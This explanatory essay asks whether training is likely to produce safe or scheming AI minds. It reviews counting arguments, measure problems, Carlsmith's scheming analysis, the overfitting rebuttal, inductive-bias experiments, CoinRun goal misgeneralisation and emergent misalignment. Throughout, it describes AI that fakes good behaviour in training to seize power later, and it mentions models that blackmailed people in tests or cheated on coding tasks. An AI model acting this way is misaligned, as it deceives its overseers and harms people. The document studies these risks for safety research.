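Suppose that Nayebi's proofs apply to real machines, so that at least one possible mind is both corrigible and far more capable than people. We would still want to know whether such minds are common. The space of possible minds can't settle this by itself, because "most" has no meaning there until someone says how much weight each mind gets. Without those weights, an optimist can point to all the kind minds in the space and a pessimist can reply that they are a tiny fraction of it, but neither has shown what most minds are like.

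### What "most" means

A *measure* is a rule that assigns a weight to each part of a space. The eight designs in the earlier example are a finite set, so we could give each a weight of one eighth. We can't weight an infinite set of programs equally if the weights have to add up to 1. If each program weighs a millionth, a million and one of them add up to more than 1, and any other equal weight above zero fails in the same way. If each program weighs zero, the total is zero. Some programs must therefore weigh more than others, and whoever defines the measure has to choose which.

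We could try to avoid the choice by going through a list of minds and tracking what share are safe. Yampolskiy gives each mind its own whole number, so such a list exists. But the share depends on the order of the list. In the usual order, half of the whole numbers are even. In the order 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on, every number still appears exactly once, but only a third of those we pass are even. If the even numbers stood for safe minds, reordering the list would lower the share of safe minds from a half to a third.

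A limit on size makes the space finite, as in Yudkowsky's example of minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer. We can then give every string of bits the same weight, but this gives minds very unequal weights. More than 99.9 per cent of the strings are within ten bits of the limit, because each extra bit doubles the number of strings. A short program also appears many times, each time padded with different unused bits, so a mind whose program is ten bits shorter than another's appears 1,024 times as often.

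### Random chords and random goals

A puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand shows that the trouble isn't confined to infinite lists of programs. Draw a circle, and inside it a triangle with three equal sides and its corners on the circle. A chord is a straight line that joins two points on the circle. What is the probability that a random chord is longer than a side of the triangle? We can draw the chord in at least three natural ways:

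- **By its ends.** Pick two random points on the circle and join them. Turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first point. The corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if the second point lands on the arc opposite the first. The probability is 1/3.
- **By its distance from the centre.** Pick a radius, then a random point on it, and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. A side of the triangle would cross at the halfway mark, so the chord is longer if the point is in the inner half. The probability is 1/2.
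- **By its midpoint.** Pick a random point inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its middle. The chord is longer if the point falls within a smaller circle half as wide, which covers a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

All three methods use equal weights, but they apply them to different things. The question has no right answer until we know how the chord is drawn. If a machine draws it by spinning two pointers and joining their tips, for example, the right answer is 1/3.

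In 2026 a writer on AI safety applied the puzzle to the goals of AI. Goals have no natural layout, yet people who argue that a superintelligent AI will probably have hostile goals often assume something like equal weights across them. The writer compared choosing a layout to choosing a map projection. Greenland looks almost as large as Africa on some maps, and the same region of goals could likewise look large or small depending on the layout.

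The same effect arises with a hypothetical AI that will reserve a square of land for people and cover everything else with paperclip factories. All we know about its goal is that each side of the square will be between 0 and 100 kilometres long. People will survive if the sides are at least 50 kilometres, so we can call those goals friendly. If we give equal weight to equal ranges of length, half of the possible goals are friendly.

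We could just as well describe the goals by area. The square then covers between 0 and 10,000 square kilometres, and people need 2,500. If we give equal weight to equal ranges of area, three quarters of the goals are friendly. The goals and the AI are the same as before. To know which figure to use, we would have to find out how the AI got its goal.

### Carlsmith's counting argument

The best-known argument that a kind of mind is more likely because more possible minds are of that kind concerns *scheming*, which means behaving well in training in order to gain power later. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023) sets out the argument with the example of an AI whose developers reward it for collecting gold coins. The AI could score well because it wants gold coins, because it wants something that nearly always goes with them, such as round golden things, or because it wants the reward itself.

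But it might want there to be as many paperclips as possible over the whole of the future. Such an AI could collect coins because it expects that otherwise the developers will change its goal before it has the power to make many paperclips. An AI that wanted staples would have the same reason to collect coins, as would one that wanted happiness. The argument then goes:

1. An AI that scores well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal.
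2. A schemer that scores well can have almost any long-term goal, provided that scheming is a good way to achieve such goals.
3. There are therefore more possible schemers that score well than possible non-schemers that do.
4. So, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument, and he doesn't endorse its last step. That step would follow if training were equally likely to produce each of the AIs that score well, but he sees no good reason to assume that. He compares it to guessing where a man named Bob ate dinner. If the town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, counting restaurants gives a 91 per cent chance that he ate Chinese food rather than Mexican, while counting cuisines gives 50 per cent. Both figures are misleading if Bob loves Mexican food.

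Counting also leaves out how powerful selection can be. Factories build cars even though most arrangements of car parts are not cars. Carlsmith imagines 2^100 scheming goals for each non-scheming goal, and supposes that each step of training can cut the remaining possibilities in half. A hundred steps would then be enough to overcome the imbalance, and a large training run may well have more than a million.

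Carlsmith made up the ratio, and the calculation also ignores that schemers score well in training by definition, so the score alone can't eliminate them. Something else has to count against them, and he suggests the extra reasoning that scheming requires. A schemer must work out that it should behave, and must keep checking whether it could now seize power. In a network with room for 10,000 steps of reasoning, ten steps spent on the first task use about 0.1 per cent of the computation. A schemer might need fewer parameters because its goal could be simpler, but he estimates the reduction at no more than a millionth of the network's parameters. He therefore guesses that the extra reasoning outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal, though he treats the comparison as very rough.

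Carlsmith gives more weight to a version he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for an AI to end up as a schemer and still score well, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have some further reason to think that training won't produce one. He contrasts this with an AI that behaves well because it wants the laboratory's staff to get pay rises. That is also possible, but few goals would lead to that behavior, so he sees no need to worry about it.

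Carlsmith admits that the hazy version is unprincipled. "Seriously" could mean a probability of 2 per cent or 60. He puts the probability at about 25 per cent for an AI that pursues goals, understands its situation and is somewhat more capable than people, but he bases this estimate on judgement rather than counting.

### The parallel with overfitting

Nora Belrose and Quentin Pope replied in 2024 with *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, published on their blog AI Optimists. They argue that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn anything useful. A network *overfits* when it gets its training examples right but fails on new ones. There are far more ways to overfit than to learn, because a network that does well on new examples has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on them. By the same reasoning, we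 should expect training to produce networks that overfit.

We can check the count with a small case. There are 100 problems that add two single-digit numbers, and 19 possible answers, from 0 to 18. If we train a network on 90 of the problems, there are 19^10 ways to answer the remaining ten, or about six trillion, and only one gets all ten right. Belrose and Pope use a real experiment with four-digit numbers, in which researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible problems. The number of functions that fit the training problems has about 430 million digits. The share of them that get even half of the other problems right is too small for standard software to compute, but the network still learned to add.

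Networks can represent the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues, whose work Belrose and Pope cite, deliberately produced networks that got nearly every training example right but did no better than chance on new ones. These networks were usually close to the good ones that ordinary training finds.

Belrose and Pope trace the error to the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should treat every outcome as equally probable when we have no reason to favour any. The rule works for dice because people make them to land on each face equally often. It fails even for dice if we apply it to every angle at which a die could come to rest, since dice almost never stop on a corner. If we divide the possibilities into "it happens" and "it doesn't", the rule gives every event a 50 per cent chance.

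Critics are right that step 4 of the strict argument is invalid, but it is harder to do without the principle of indifference altogether. Carlsmith imagines a town of a thousand people, one of whom is a murderer, and asks how likely it is that the murderer is Mortimer P. Snodgrass if we know nothing else. Most of us would say about one in a thousand, and we would like to know why that reasoning is sensible here but not for goals.

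The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed applying indifference only to whatever explains the other variables. If the AI in the example above first chose a length for its square of land, and the area followed, we should spread our weights over lengths. By the same rule, if an AI had a separate slot for its goal and its behaviour followed from what was in the slot, we might count goals but not behaviours. The parallel with overfitting would then no longer hold. Belrose and Pope reply that training shapes behaviour, and that a "goal" is a label people attach to it afterwards. Carlsmith objects that someone who books a flight because they want to go to New York really is acting on a goal, and that a strategic AI could do the same. Even if Carlsmith is right, something about the training explains which goal ended up in the slot, so Huemer's rule would have us apply indifference to that instead.

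Belrose and Pope think their criticism also defeats the hazy argument. They say people used to feel that networks might well overfit because there were many ways to do it, and that this feeling was a poor guide. Carlsmith accepts the history but not the conclusion. He says it was reasonable to give overfitting a substantial probability before anyone had trained a large network. We have since learned that overfitting is rare, but he says we need a further argument to conclude anything about scheming from that.

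He returns to the example of Bob. Learning that Bob went golfing last week, although his town has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses, hardly affects where we think he ate. It would matter more if we learned that he had sought out Mexican food in another town full of Chinese restaurants. So Belrose and Pope need to identify something that training favours, and show both that it explains why networks succeed on new examples and that schemers lack it. A preference for simple functions might explain the success, but it isn't obvious that this counts against schemers, whose goals can be very simple. Schemers don't lack consistency either, since they pursue the same goal in training and afterwards.

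Another reader replied that networks avoid overfitting only because people learned how to train them. Early attempts went wrong in various ways, and people kept the techniques that worked. If so, the fact that today's networks avoid overfitting doesn't show that it was a mistake to expect trouble, and we may not yet have found the techniques that prevent scheming. One of Belrose and Pope's examples gives this some support. They point out that wider networks usually do better on new examples, even though they can represent more bad functions. But they explain in a note that this holds when people set the starting weights and the size of the training steps in a particular way.

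Overfitting is also easier to detect than scheming. Anyone can detect overfitting by trying the network on new problems, whereas a schemer would try to pass whatever test it was given. Researchers improved their methods by watching networks fail, but they might not be able to learn from schemers in the same way.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously is "perhaps 0.1% or less". The parody can't support a figure that low, because it only removes a reason to expect schemers. Any estimate then has to rest on what we can learn about training itself, and their low figure depends on the brief arguments they offer about it.

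### Did the existence claim turn into a lottery?

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges extends the criticism to the argument from possible minds, comparing that argument to one creationists make about proteins. Creationists argue that only a tiny fraction of possible proteins do anything useful, so none could have arisen by chance. But evolution modifies existing proteins rather than picking them at random from all the possible ones. The protein that lets us see green would be very hard to assemble from nothing, but it is about 96 per cent similar to the one for red, so evolution could produce either by altering the other.

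Gyges thinks that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make the same mistake. In Gyges's view, they first claimed that dangerous minds exist somewhere in a vast space of possible minds, and later wrote as if building an AI meant picking a mind from that space at random.

The charge doesn't fit the essay where Gyges says the problem started, Yudkowsky's *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*. Yudkowsky's stated moral is to "resist the temptation to generalize over all of mind design space", and he makes no claim about what most minds want. He also recommends discussing what a mind does as a result of how it is made, which is nearly the opposite of treating it as a random draw. Gyges concedes that the essay doesn't assert a random draw and could be read as a proof that something is possible.

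Two Arbital pages make similarly careful claims. According to one, the width of the space doesn't stop us from thinking about properties that most designs might have, so what most designs are like is a separate question. The other gives two reasons to care about orthogonality: people could build a nice AI, and they could fail to, in which case the AI wouldn't decide to be nice by itself. Both could be true whether people succeeded nearly every time or hardly ever.

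Gyges has better evidence from later texts. MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) claims that a superintelligence with a "randomly generated utility function" would do nothing worthwhile with the galaxy. Gyges calls this "pretty conclusive", but the claim is only about what would happen if someone generated a goal at random. At the start of the same post, MIRI gives a different reason for concern: nobody knows how to make a self-modifying AI with known and stable preferences. That ignorance is a good reason to expect mistakes, whatever the size of the space of possible minds.

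Gyges also quotes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that an AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". This really is a claim about nearly all AI systems. Gyges argues that it makes sense only if one imagines a random draw. That argument goes too far, because we could call a bridge vanishingly unlikely to stand if its builders know no engineering, without having counted the possible bridges.

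To support the claim, the book's companion website argues in *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...* that training can reward the same good performance in AIs with many different motives. An AI that learns to paint a barn red may come to like smooth movements of its arm, or bright colours, or approving looks. This argument is about the results of training, not all possible minds, so the objection to drawing from the whole space does not apply. But it still faces the difficulty that Carlsmith found in step 4, because the fact that many motives would get the barn painted doesn't show how likely training is to produce each one.

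The existence claim and the pessimistic claim are both in this literature, and readers can easily take the first as support for the second. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* makes a similar complaint, that people defend a thesis about what is possible and then rely on a much bolder one, according to which efforts to make AI safe are extremely unlikely to succeed. A reader of the 2008 essay had earlier drawn the distinction in a discussion of AIs that torture simulated people. The reader thought the danger depended on whether someone might build such an AI on purpose, or might make a tiny error while trying to build a friendly one, and had almost nothing to do with the share of the space of possible minds that such AIs occupy.

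### The best case for counting

Some defenders of counting accept all this but say that Belrose and Pope have attacked a poor version of it. They say we should count settings of a network's weights instead of functions, because many settings compute the same function, and simple functions tend to have more settings than complicated ones. If we count settings, we should expect a network to learn the simple rule for addition rather than one of the trillions of arbitrary alternatives, so the count no longer leads us to expect overfitting.

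Giving simpler goals more weight may still leave friendly goals with a tiny share. Suppose that each extra bit in a goal's description halves the goal's weight, and that every friendly goal's description has to include the same 1,000 bits about what people value. Friendly goals then have at most about 2^−1000 of the total weight. We could describe the goals in a different language, but if a program that translates between the two languages takes 100 bits, no description can become more than 100 bits shorter, and the share is still at most about 2^−900.

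Friendly goals would get a large share only if we used a language in which "what people value" was already a basic term. Defenders argue that choosing such a language would assume the answer. Bertrand's three methods disagree only over whether the probability is a quarter, a third or a half. If every natural measure gives friendly goals a tiny share, it hardly matters which one we choose.

In the 2026 discussion of Bertrand's puzzle, one participant imagined a network with a quadrillion layers and every possible setting of its weights. The participant argued that some settings would give a superintelligence, but only a vanishing fraction of those would be friendly unless the way of choosing settings included very specific information. The original writer replied that counting measures is just another counting argument. This answers the claim that *most* measures are unfavourable, but not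 the claim that a measure must contain specific information to give friendly goals a large share. The second claim seems right if friendly goals are as complicated as the defenders think.

Safe minds may not be rare if we only ask that an AI be safe, since an AI can avoid causing a catastrophe without sharing our values. Gyges observes that an untrained network outputs either nothing or noise. If we count every setting of the weights, then nearly all networks are safe because nearly all are useless. The pessimistic figure appears only when we limit the count to highly capable networks. That limit is reasonable, but it shows how much the answer depends on what we count.

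The original writer also gave a more important answer, using the example of legs. Of all the DNA sequences that would grow into an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a vanishingly small fraction would produce legs, since most would produce shapeless lumps of brain or something like it. From that count, we would expect intelligent animals with legs to be almost impossibly rare. They are common because natural selection favoured animals that could move around, and so supplied the specific information needed to describe legs.

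Selection made legs common because they helped the animals that had them. It could also make safety common among AI systems, but only if something in the way people make those systems favours it. The writer thought that nobody yet knows how hard this is to arrange.

Human writing is one source of information. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* notes that developers first train today's systems on a vast amount of human content, which plausibly gives them many human-like qualities. That content certainly supplies more than 1,000 bits of information. But it describes swindlers as well as good people, so a network could learn all of it and still not be safe.

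Carlsmith suggests that the missing information might be modest, because a highly capable AI will need to understand what people value in any case. Suppose it has 2^50 concepts, or about a quadrillion. Fifty bits are enough to pick out any one of them, so making "what people value" its goal might take only 50 bits more than the AI already has. He expects the details of this sort of argument to be tricky, but it would reduce the problem from 1,000 bits to 50. If an AI picked its goal at random from among its concepts, the odds of picking this one would still be about one in a quadrillion, so training would have to select it.

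The participant who imagined the giant network agreed that nearly all the work lies in finding out what training does. This participant put the chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly at one in 10^9999, but raised it to about 20 per cent for one that developers had built from a system trained on human text, and to perhaps 50 per cent after further training. These were the first numbers that came to mind, but they are typical of such reasoning, in which beliefs about training outweigh even an extremely small starting probability.

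The claim that some possible mind is both safe and far more capable than people would be equally true whether developers were going to produce one in 99 of every 100 attempts or in one of every million. The same goes for the claim that some possible mind is capable and hostile. Neither claim gives us any reason to be optimistic or pessimistic about the AI systems that people will typically make.

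## Which possible minds training produces

To find out what those systems will be like, we have to look at how people make them. Developers choose a starting point in the space of possible minds and a procedure for moving away from it, rather than drawing a mind at random. The procedure ends at one design, although a vast number of others would have passed the same test.

### How training settles on one network

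Developers first choose a neural network's *architecture*, which is how many layers it has, how many units each layer contains and how the units connect. This fixes the number of weights, and every setting of those weights is a possible network. The developers then set the weights at random, usually to small numbers, so the network initially outputs noise.

A training program then shows the network some examples and measures how far its answers are from the correct ones. For each weight, it calculates whether a slight increase would make the error larger or smaller. It adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats the process with new examples, often millions of times. This method is called *gradient descent*. The usual version, *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), uses a small random batch of examples for each step.

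Language models go through several rounds of training. In *pretraining*, the network learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of human writing. In *post-training*, developers adjust it with sample conversations, ratings and rewards until it acts as a helpful assistant.

A very small network shows why the data doesn't settle the result. Suppose that it controls a character in a video game and scores each spot on the screen by how much the spot is worth walking to. It has two weights, c for coins and w for walls:

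score = c × (coin signal) + w × (wall signal)

In every training example, a coin lies beside a wall, so both signals are 1, and the correct score is 1. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit these examples perfectly, including c = 1 and w = 0, which make the network respond only to coins, and c = 0 and w = 1, which make it ignore them.

If both weights start at zero, gradient descent raises them together and stops at 0.5 each. But suppose coins are small and hard to see, so the coin signal is only 0.1. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its signal, so w grows ten times as fast as c, and training stops at about w = 0.99 and c = 0.099. This network gives a wall without a coin a score of 0.99, and a coin without a wall a score of 0.01. The network came to rely on walls because they were easier to learn about, even though nothing in the correct answers favoured them over coins.

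This is an example of *inductive bias*, the tendency of a training method to settle on some solutions that fit the data over others. Every method has an inductive bias, because many solutions always fit the data. Whether training tends to produce safe minds depends largely on which solutions its inductive bias favours.

### Drawing the weights at random

Inductive bias could come from gradient descent, as it did in the small network, or from the architecture. Architecture matters because some functions correspond to far more settings of the weights than others. Suppose a network has 100 weights with four possible values each. It computes one function whenever 20 of the weights have particular values, whatever the other 80 are, so 4^80 settings, or about 10^48, compute that function. A second function requires particular values for all 100 weights, so only one setting computes it. If both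 functions fit the data and we draw settings at random, in practice we will only see the first.

Researchers can separate the effect of SGD from that of the architecture by comparing networks trained with SGD to networks with randomly drawn weights, keeping only the random ones that fit the training data. If both kinds do equally well on new examples, most of their ability to generalize must come from the architecture.

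Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, made this comparison with handwritten digits. They trained a network on 10,000 images to tell even digits from odd ones. Once it made no mistakes on those images, they recorded how it labelled 100 new ones, and they repeated this a million times from different random starts. A network of this size can fit the training data and still label the new images in any of the 2^100 (about 10^30) possible ways. Drawing networks at random until one fitted all 10,000 images would take far too long, so they estimated the results of random drawing with a mathematical approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks.

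The same few tens of labellings, out of the 10^30, accounted for 90 per cent of the results of SGD and 90 per cent of the estimated results of random drawing. Networks trained by SGD mislabelled 1.88 per cent of the new images on average, and randomly drawn networks 1.61 per cent. If every labelling had been equally likely, more than half of the networks would have made between 47 and 53 mistakes, and only about one in 10^25 would have made three or fewer. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the architecture is the main reason networks do well on new examples, and that SGD makes only a secondary difference.

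Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested this more directly in 2023, in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*. They drew weights at random until a network fitted the training data, a method they call "guess and check". It is only practical for tiny problems because the number of guesses needed grows quickly with the number of training images. A network that chose between two labels at random would label 16 images correctly about once in 65,000 attempts, and 32 images about once in four billion. According to the slides for a talk on the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, they used between 2 and 32 training images and a network with more than 10,000 weights. The guessed networks' accuracy on new images was comparable to that of networks trained with SGD, even though the same network could fit the training images and still get all 10,000 test images wrong.

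Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the experiment in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* and found that this last result depends on the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from weights spread evenly between −1 and 1. Weights that large make a network very confident, so its error becomes tiny as soon as it labels every training image correctly, and SGD practically stops. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, SGD got 83.6 per cent of new images right and guessing got 82.8 per cent. With a standard choice of starting weights, SGD rose to 96.3 per cent while guessing stayed about the same, so the guessed networks made more than four times as many mistakes.

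Peleg and Hein also varied the size of the networks. Making them wider improved the results of SGD but hardly affected guessing, so in their experiments the benefit of width came from SGD. Adding layers made both methods worse. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025), a theoretical paper, proves that in a simplified kind of network guessing gets worse with width but better with depth. The depth result is the opposite of what Peleg and Hein found, so the effect of size may depend on the kind of network.

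The amount of training data may explain much of the disagreement. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that the conflicting experiments used training sets of very different sizes. They tested sizes in between on a simplified kind of network and found that the advantage of gradient methods over random drawing generally shrank as the training set grew. That would fit both the large gap that Peleg and Hein found with 16 images and the small one that Mingard and colleagues found with 10,000.

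There is also a mathematical reason to expect random drawing to work when there is enough data. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a large network and suppose that a much smaller one could explain the same data. The small network can be hidden inside the large one in an enormous number of ways, just as the function in the earlier example left 80 weights free. Random draws that fit the data will therefore mostly behave like the small network. If the small network has width w and depth d, and the large one has width W and depth D, the error on new examples shrinks roughly in proportion to

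(w × d × W × D) / (number of training examples)

Suppose the small network is 10 units wide and 3 layers deep, and the large one is 1,000 wide and 10 deep. The large network has about nine million weights, but the product is only 300,000. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the guarantee starts to be informative at about that many training examples. Madhow and Wang prove a weaker guarantee for when an adversary has altered some of the training answers.

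So researchers still disagree about how much of the bias comes from SGD. But even the guessed networks in the experiment with 16 images were right about 83 per cent of the time, compared with half for random labels. Neither method comes close to treating all the functions that fit the data as equally likely, which the strict counting argument for scheming requires.

*Neural Redshift* (2024), however, attributes the guess-and-check results to a preference for simple functions built into the usual architectures. It reports that the results hold when the error is measured differently but disappear with an architecture designed to lack this preference. A preference for simple functions also doesn't necessarily favour safe ones. All these experiments tested networks on new images of the same kind as the training images. But to learn what goal an agent has acquired, we have to put it in a situation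 where different goals lead to different behaviour, for instance by moving the coin away from the wall.

### Guessing near a trained model

Random guessing works surprisingly well for improving a language model after pretraining, though it could never produce a modern chatbot from nothing. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) took language models with between half a billion and 32 billion weights and made small random changes to all the weights at once. These changes rarely helped small models, but a substantial share of them made large models better at some task, such as arithmetic puzzles, and that share rose steadily with model size.

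Gan and Isola turned this into a training method. It makes up to 5,000 random changes, keeps the 50 that score best on some practice problems, and has the resulting 50 models vote on each answer. On models with up to eight billion weights, it mostly matched or beat standard post-training methods that used the same amount of computation. Part of the gain came from better formatting rather than better reasoning, which they say is also true of some standard methods.

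Pretraining on varied material seems essential. A smaller experiment used networks trained to continue curves. Small changes to an untrained network did almost nothing useful. After pretraining on many kinds of curve, the same sort of change produced networks that continued the test curve in many different ways, some very accurately. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network already continued lines almost perfectly, and changing it did not improve it.

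Networks that perform tasks well are very rare in the whole space of possible networks but common near a large pretrained model. This matters for the argument from possible minds because it means that most of the selection happens before post-training begins, and the text that developers use for pretraining may affect a model's values as well as its skills. Gan and Isola measured only skills, so we can't infer from their work how common safe minds are near a pretrained model.

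### The coin at the end of the level

The small network with its coins and walls is modeled on a real experiment. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It received a reward of 10 for collecting the coin and no reward for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

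After the agent had learned to play well, Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. It had apparently learned to go right, which had always earned the reward and was probably easier to learn than looking for a coin. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal.

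An agent that ignores the coin will still pick it up quite often, because the coin is sometimes in the way. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the original way collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, while a baseline agent collected it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent's score is therefore weak evidence of partial success, and the small difference could be due to its greater skill at staying alive.

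When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became far more likely to go for the coin, and more variety helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins scattered over only the rightmost fifth of the level went for coins anywhere in the level.

A little variety in the training examples helps in the two-weight network. If we add one example of a coin without a wall, with a correct score of 1, and one of a wall without a coin, with a correct score of 0, the only solution left is c = 10 and w = 0. The real agent had far more weights, so the extra levels still left many solutions. It could have learned to look for the coin in exactly those levels and to run right in all the others. There are astronomically many rules of that kind, so a person who went by their number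 would have expected training to produce one of them. The agent learned to go for the coin instead, presumably because that was simpler than an arbitrary list of exceptions.

Results from other games were less reassuring. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a small region around the corner, so that going to the corner didn't always work, but the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. In another maze, an agent had learned to find a yellow line. Offered a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. Either choice was consistent with its training, but this particular network happened to be biased towards colour over shape.

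In a fourth game, the agent used keys to open chests and earned a reward only for opening a chest. Keys were scarce in training, so it made sense to pick up every one. When Langosco and colleagues supplied twice as many keys as chests, the agent often gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests. It had come to pursue keys as a goal, although they had been useful only for opening chests.

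These agents are tiny by current standards, and a person can list the few things an agent might confuse with a coin. The experiments support two modest conclusions, that a correct reward doesn't guarantee the intended goal and that a small amount of the right variety in training can make a large difference. The second helps only people who know what to vary, which would have been hard to tell from performance before the coin moved, because an agent that had learned to seek coins and one that had learned to go right would have had the same perfect record.

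### Traits that change together

In the earlier table of eight designs, planning ahead, keeping promises and accepting correction were three separate choices. Trained networks don't have a separate setting for each trait, and changing one trait can unintentionally change others.

The best-known evidence is a 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues on what they called *emergent misalignment*. They took language models already trained to behave well and trained them further on answers containing code with security holes. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models started to write insecure code and also gave toxic replies to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model specialised for code.

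Betley and colleagues also trained some models on secure code and others on insecure code that the text presented as educational. Neither dataset made the models misbehave in general, so exposure to faulty code can't have been enough. A plausible explanation is that people who slip security holes into someone else's program without warning tend to be careless or malicious in other ways, while teachers who show students a security hole do not. The models could have learned this association from human writing.

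A mind that writes insecure code but is otherwise kind is surely possible, since many programmers are like that. Such a mind would have fit the new data as well as a malicious one, but this training did not produce it.

If bad habits in one area can spread to others, perhaps good habits can too, though the experiment doesn't show this. Developers then wouldn't have to train every desirable trait separately. Since the experiment shows that traits can be linked, we can't estimate how often training produces a safe mind by multiplying together the chances of each trait, as we did for the workshop that got a "yes" nine times in ten.

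### What a model reads about AI

The writing that language models learn from includes a great deal about AI, from science fiction about murderous computers to research papers on scheming. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether this material makes models behave worse. They trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models differed only in what they had read about AI:

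- One learned from ordinary text.
- One learned from text from which a filter had removed most discussion of AI. The filter flagged about 9 per cent of the pretraining documents.
- One learned from ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems behave badly.
- One learned from ordinary text plus the same amount of invented documents in which AI systems face high stakes and behave well.

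Tice and colleagues then asked what an AI assistant would do in 4,174 situations, with two answers to choose from. In one, for example, the AI is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The invented documents covered situations like those in the first group of questions, which came from articles and similar material. The second group came from textbooks, and no invented documents matched it. The models chose the bad answer this often before post-training:

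| What the model read | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The last row is the most impressive because the improvement carried over to questions for which the model had seen no matching documents, so it can't just have memorised the answers. Scores on seven common tests of ability fell by at most 4 percentage points on average. Adding the good documents only in the last tenth of this training gave most of the benefit.

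The other rows are easier to overinterpret. A model choosing at random would pick the bad answer half the time, so rates of 45 and 51 per cent might reflect confusion more than a preference for the bad answer. The questions also test what a model picks from a list, which may differ from what it would do if it were designing a successor.

All four models then went through identical post-training, and the effect of pretraining lasted. When a prompt also told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI chose the bad answer 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one pretrained on ordinary text. But the model pretrained on extra stories about badly behaved AI now did better than the ordinary-text model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. The best model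 got slightly worse after post-training, which they attribute to safety examples that covered misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, but not AI systems that deceive people or seek power.

This finding is encouraging because it identifies an easy change developers can make to move a model towards safe answers. It also shows how hard the results of training are to foresee, since few people would have guessed that a model trained on additional stories about treacherous AI would score better than an ordinary one.

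### Two readings of the evidence

Yudkowsky and Soares think today's methods will give a powerful AI preferences very far from ours. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare training to evolution. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for having surviving descendants, and it would have been hard to predict from this that people would love ice cream. They expect an AI's mature preferences to be just as unrelated to what its developers rewarded.

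In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply that the book offers almost no evidence from real AI systems. They published the essay on the website of their company, Mechanize, and open it by acknowledging that critics say their work will destroy the world. They make three main objections.

The first objection is to the comparison with evolution. Evolution can change only an animal's genes, which contain none of what the animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight in the network that produces the behaviour. Barnett and colleagues think gradient descent is more like human learning, which is often predictable. For example, a child who grows up where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral will probably come to think so too.

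The difference is real, but direct access to the weights doesn't guarantee the intended goal. Gradient descent had access to every weight in the agent that played CoinRun, and the agent still ran past the coin. But people could understand the mistake, and training on a few varied levels largely corrected it. That is some way from the preferences the book calls "practically impossible to predict".

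Barnett and colleagues also dispute the evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares do give, most of which is in an online appendix. It includes models that blackmailed people in tests or cheated on coding tasks, and a chatbot that praised Hitler, all of which Yudkowsky and Soares see as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are familiar human failings, and that they are rare in the AI systems people use every day.

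They are probably right about where such behaviour comes from. The experiments on insecure code and on stories about AI suggest that models pick up patterns from human writing. But this is only partly reassuring, because an AI can be unsafe without being strange. One reader of the essay called the argument over alien preferences a red herring, because a human who became superintelligent could also be disastrous for everyone else.

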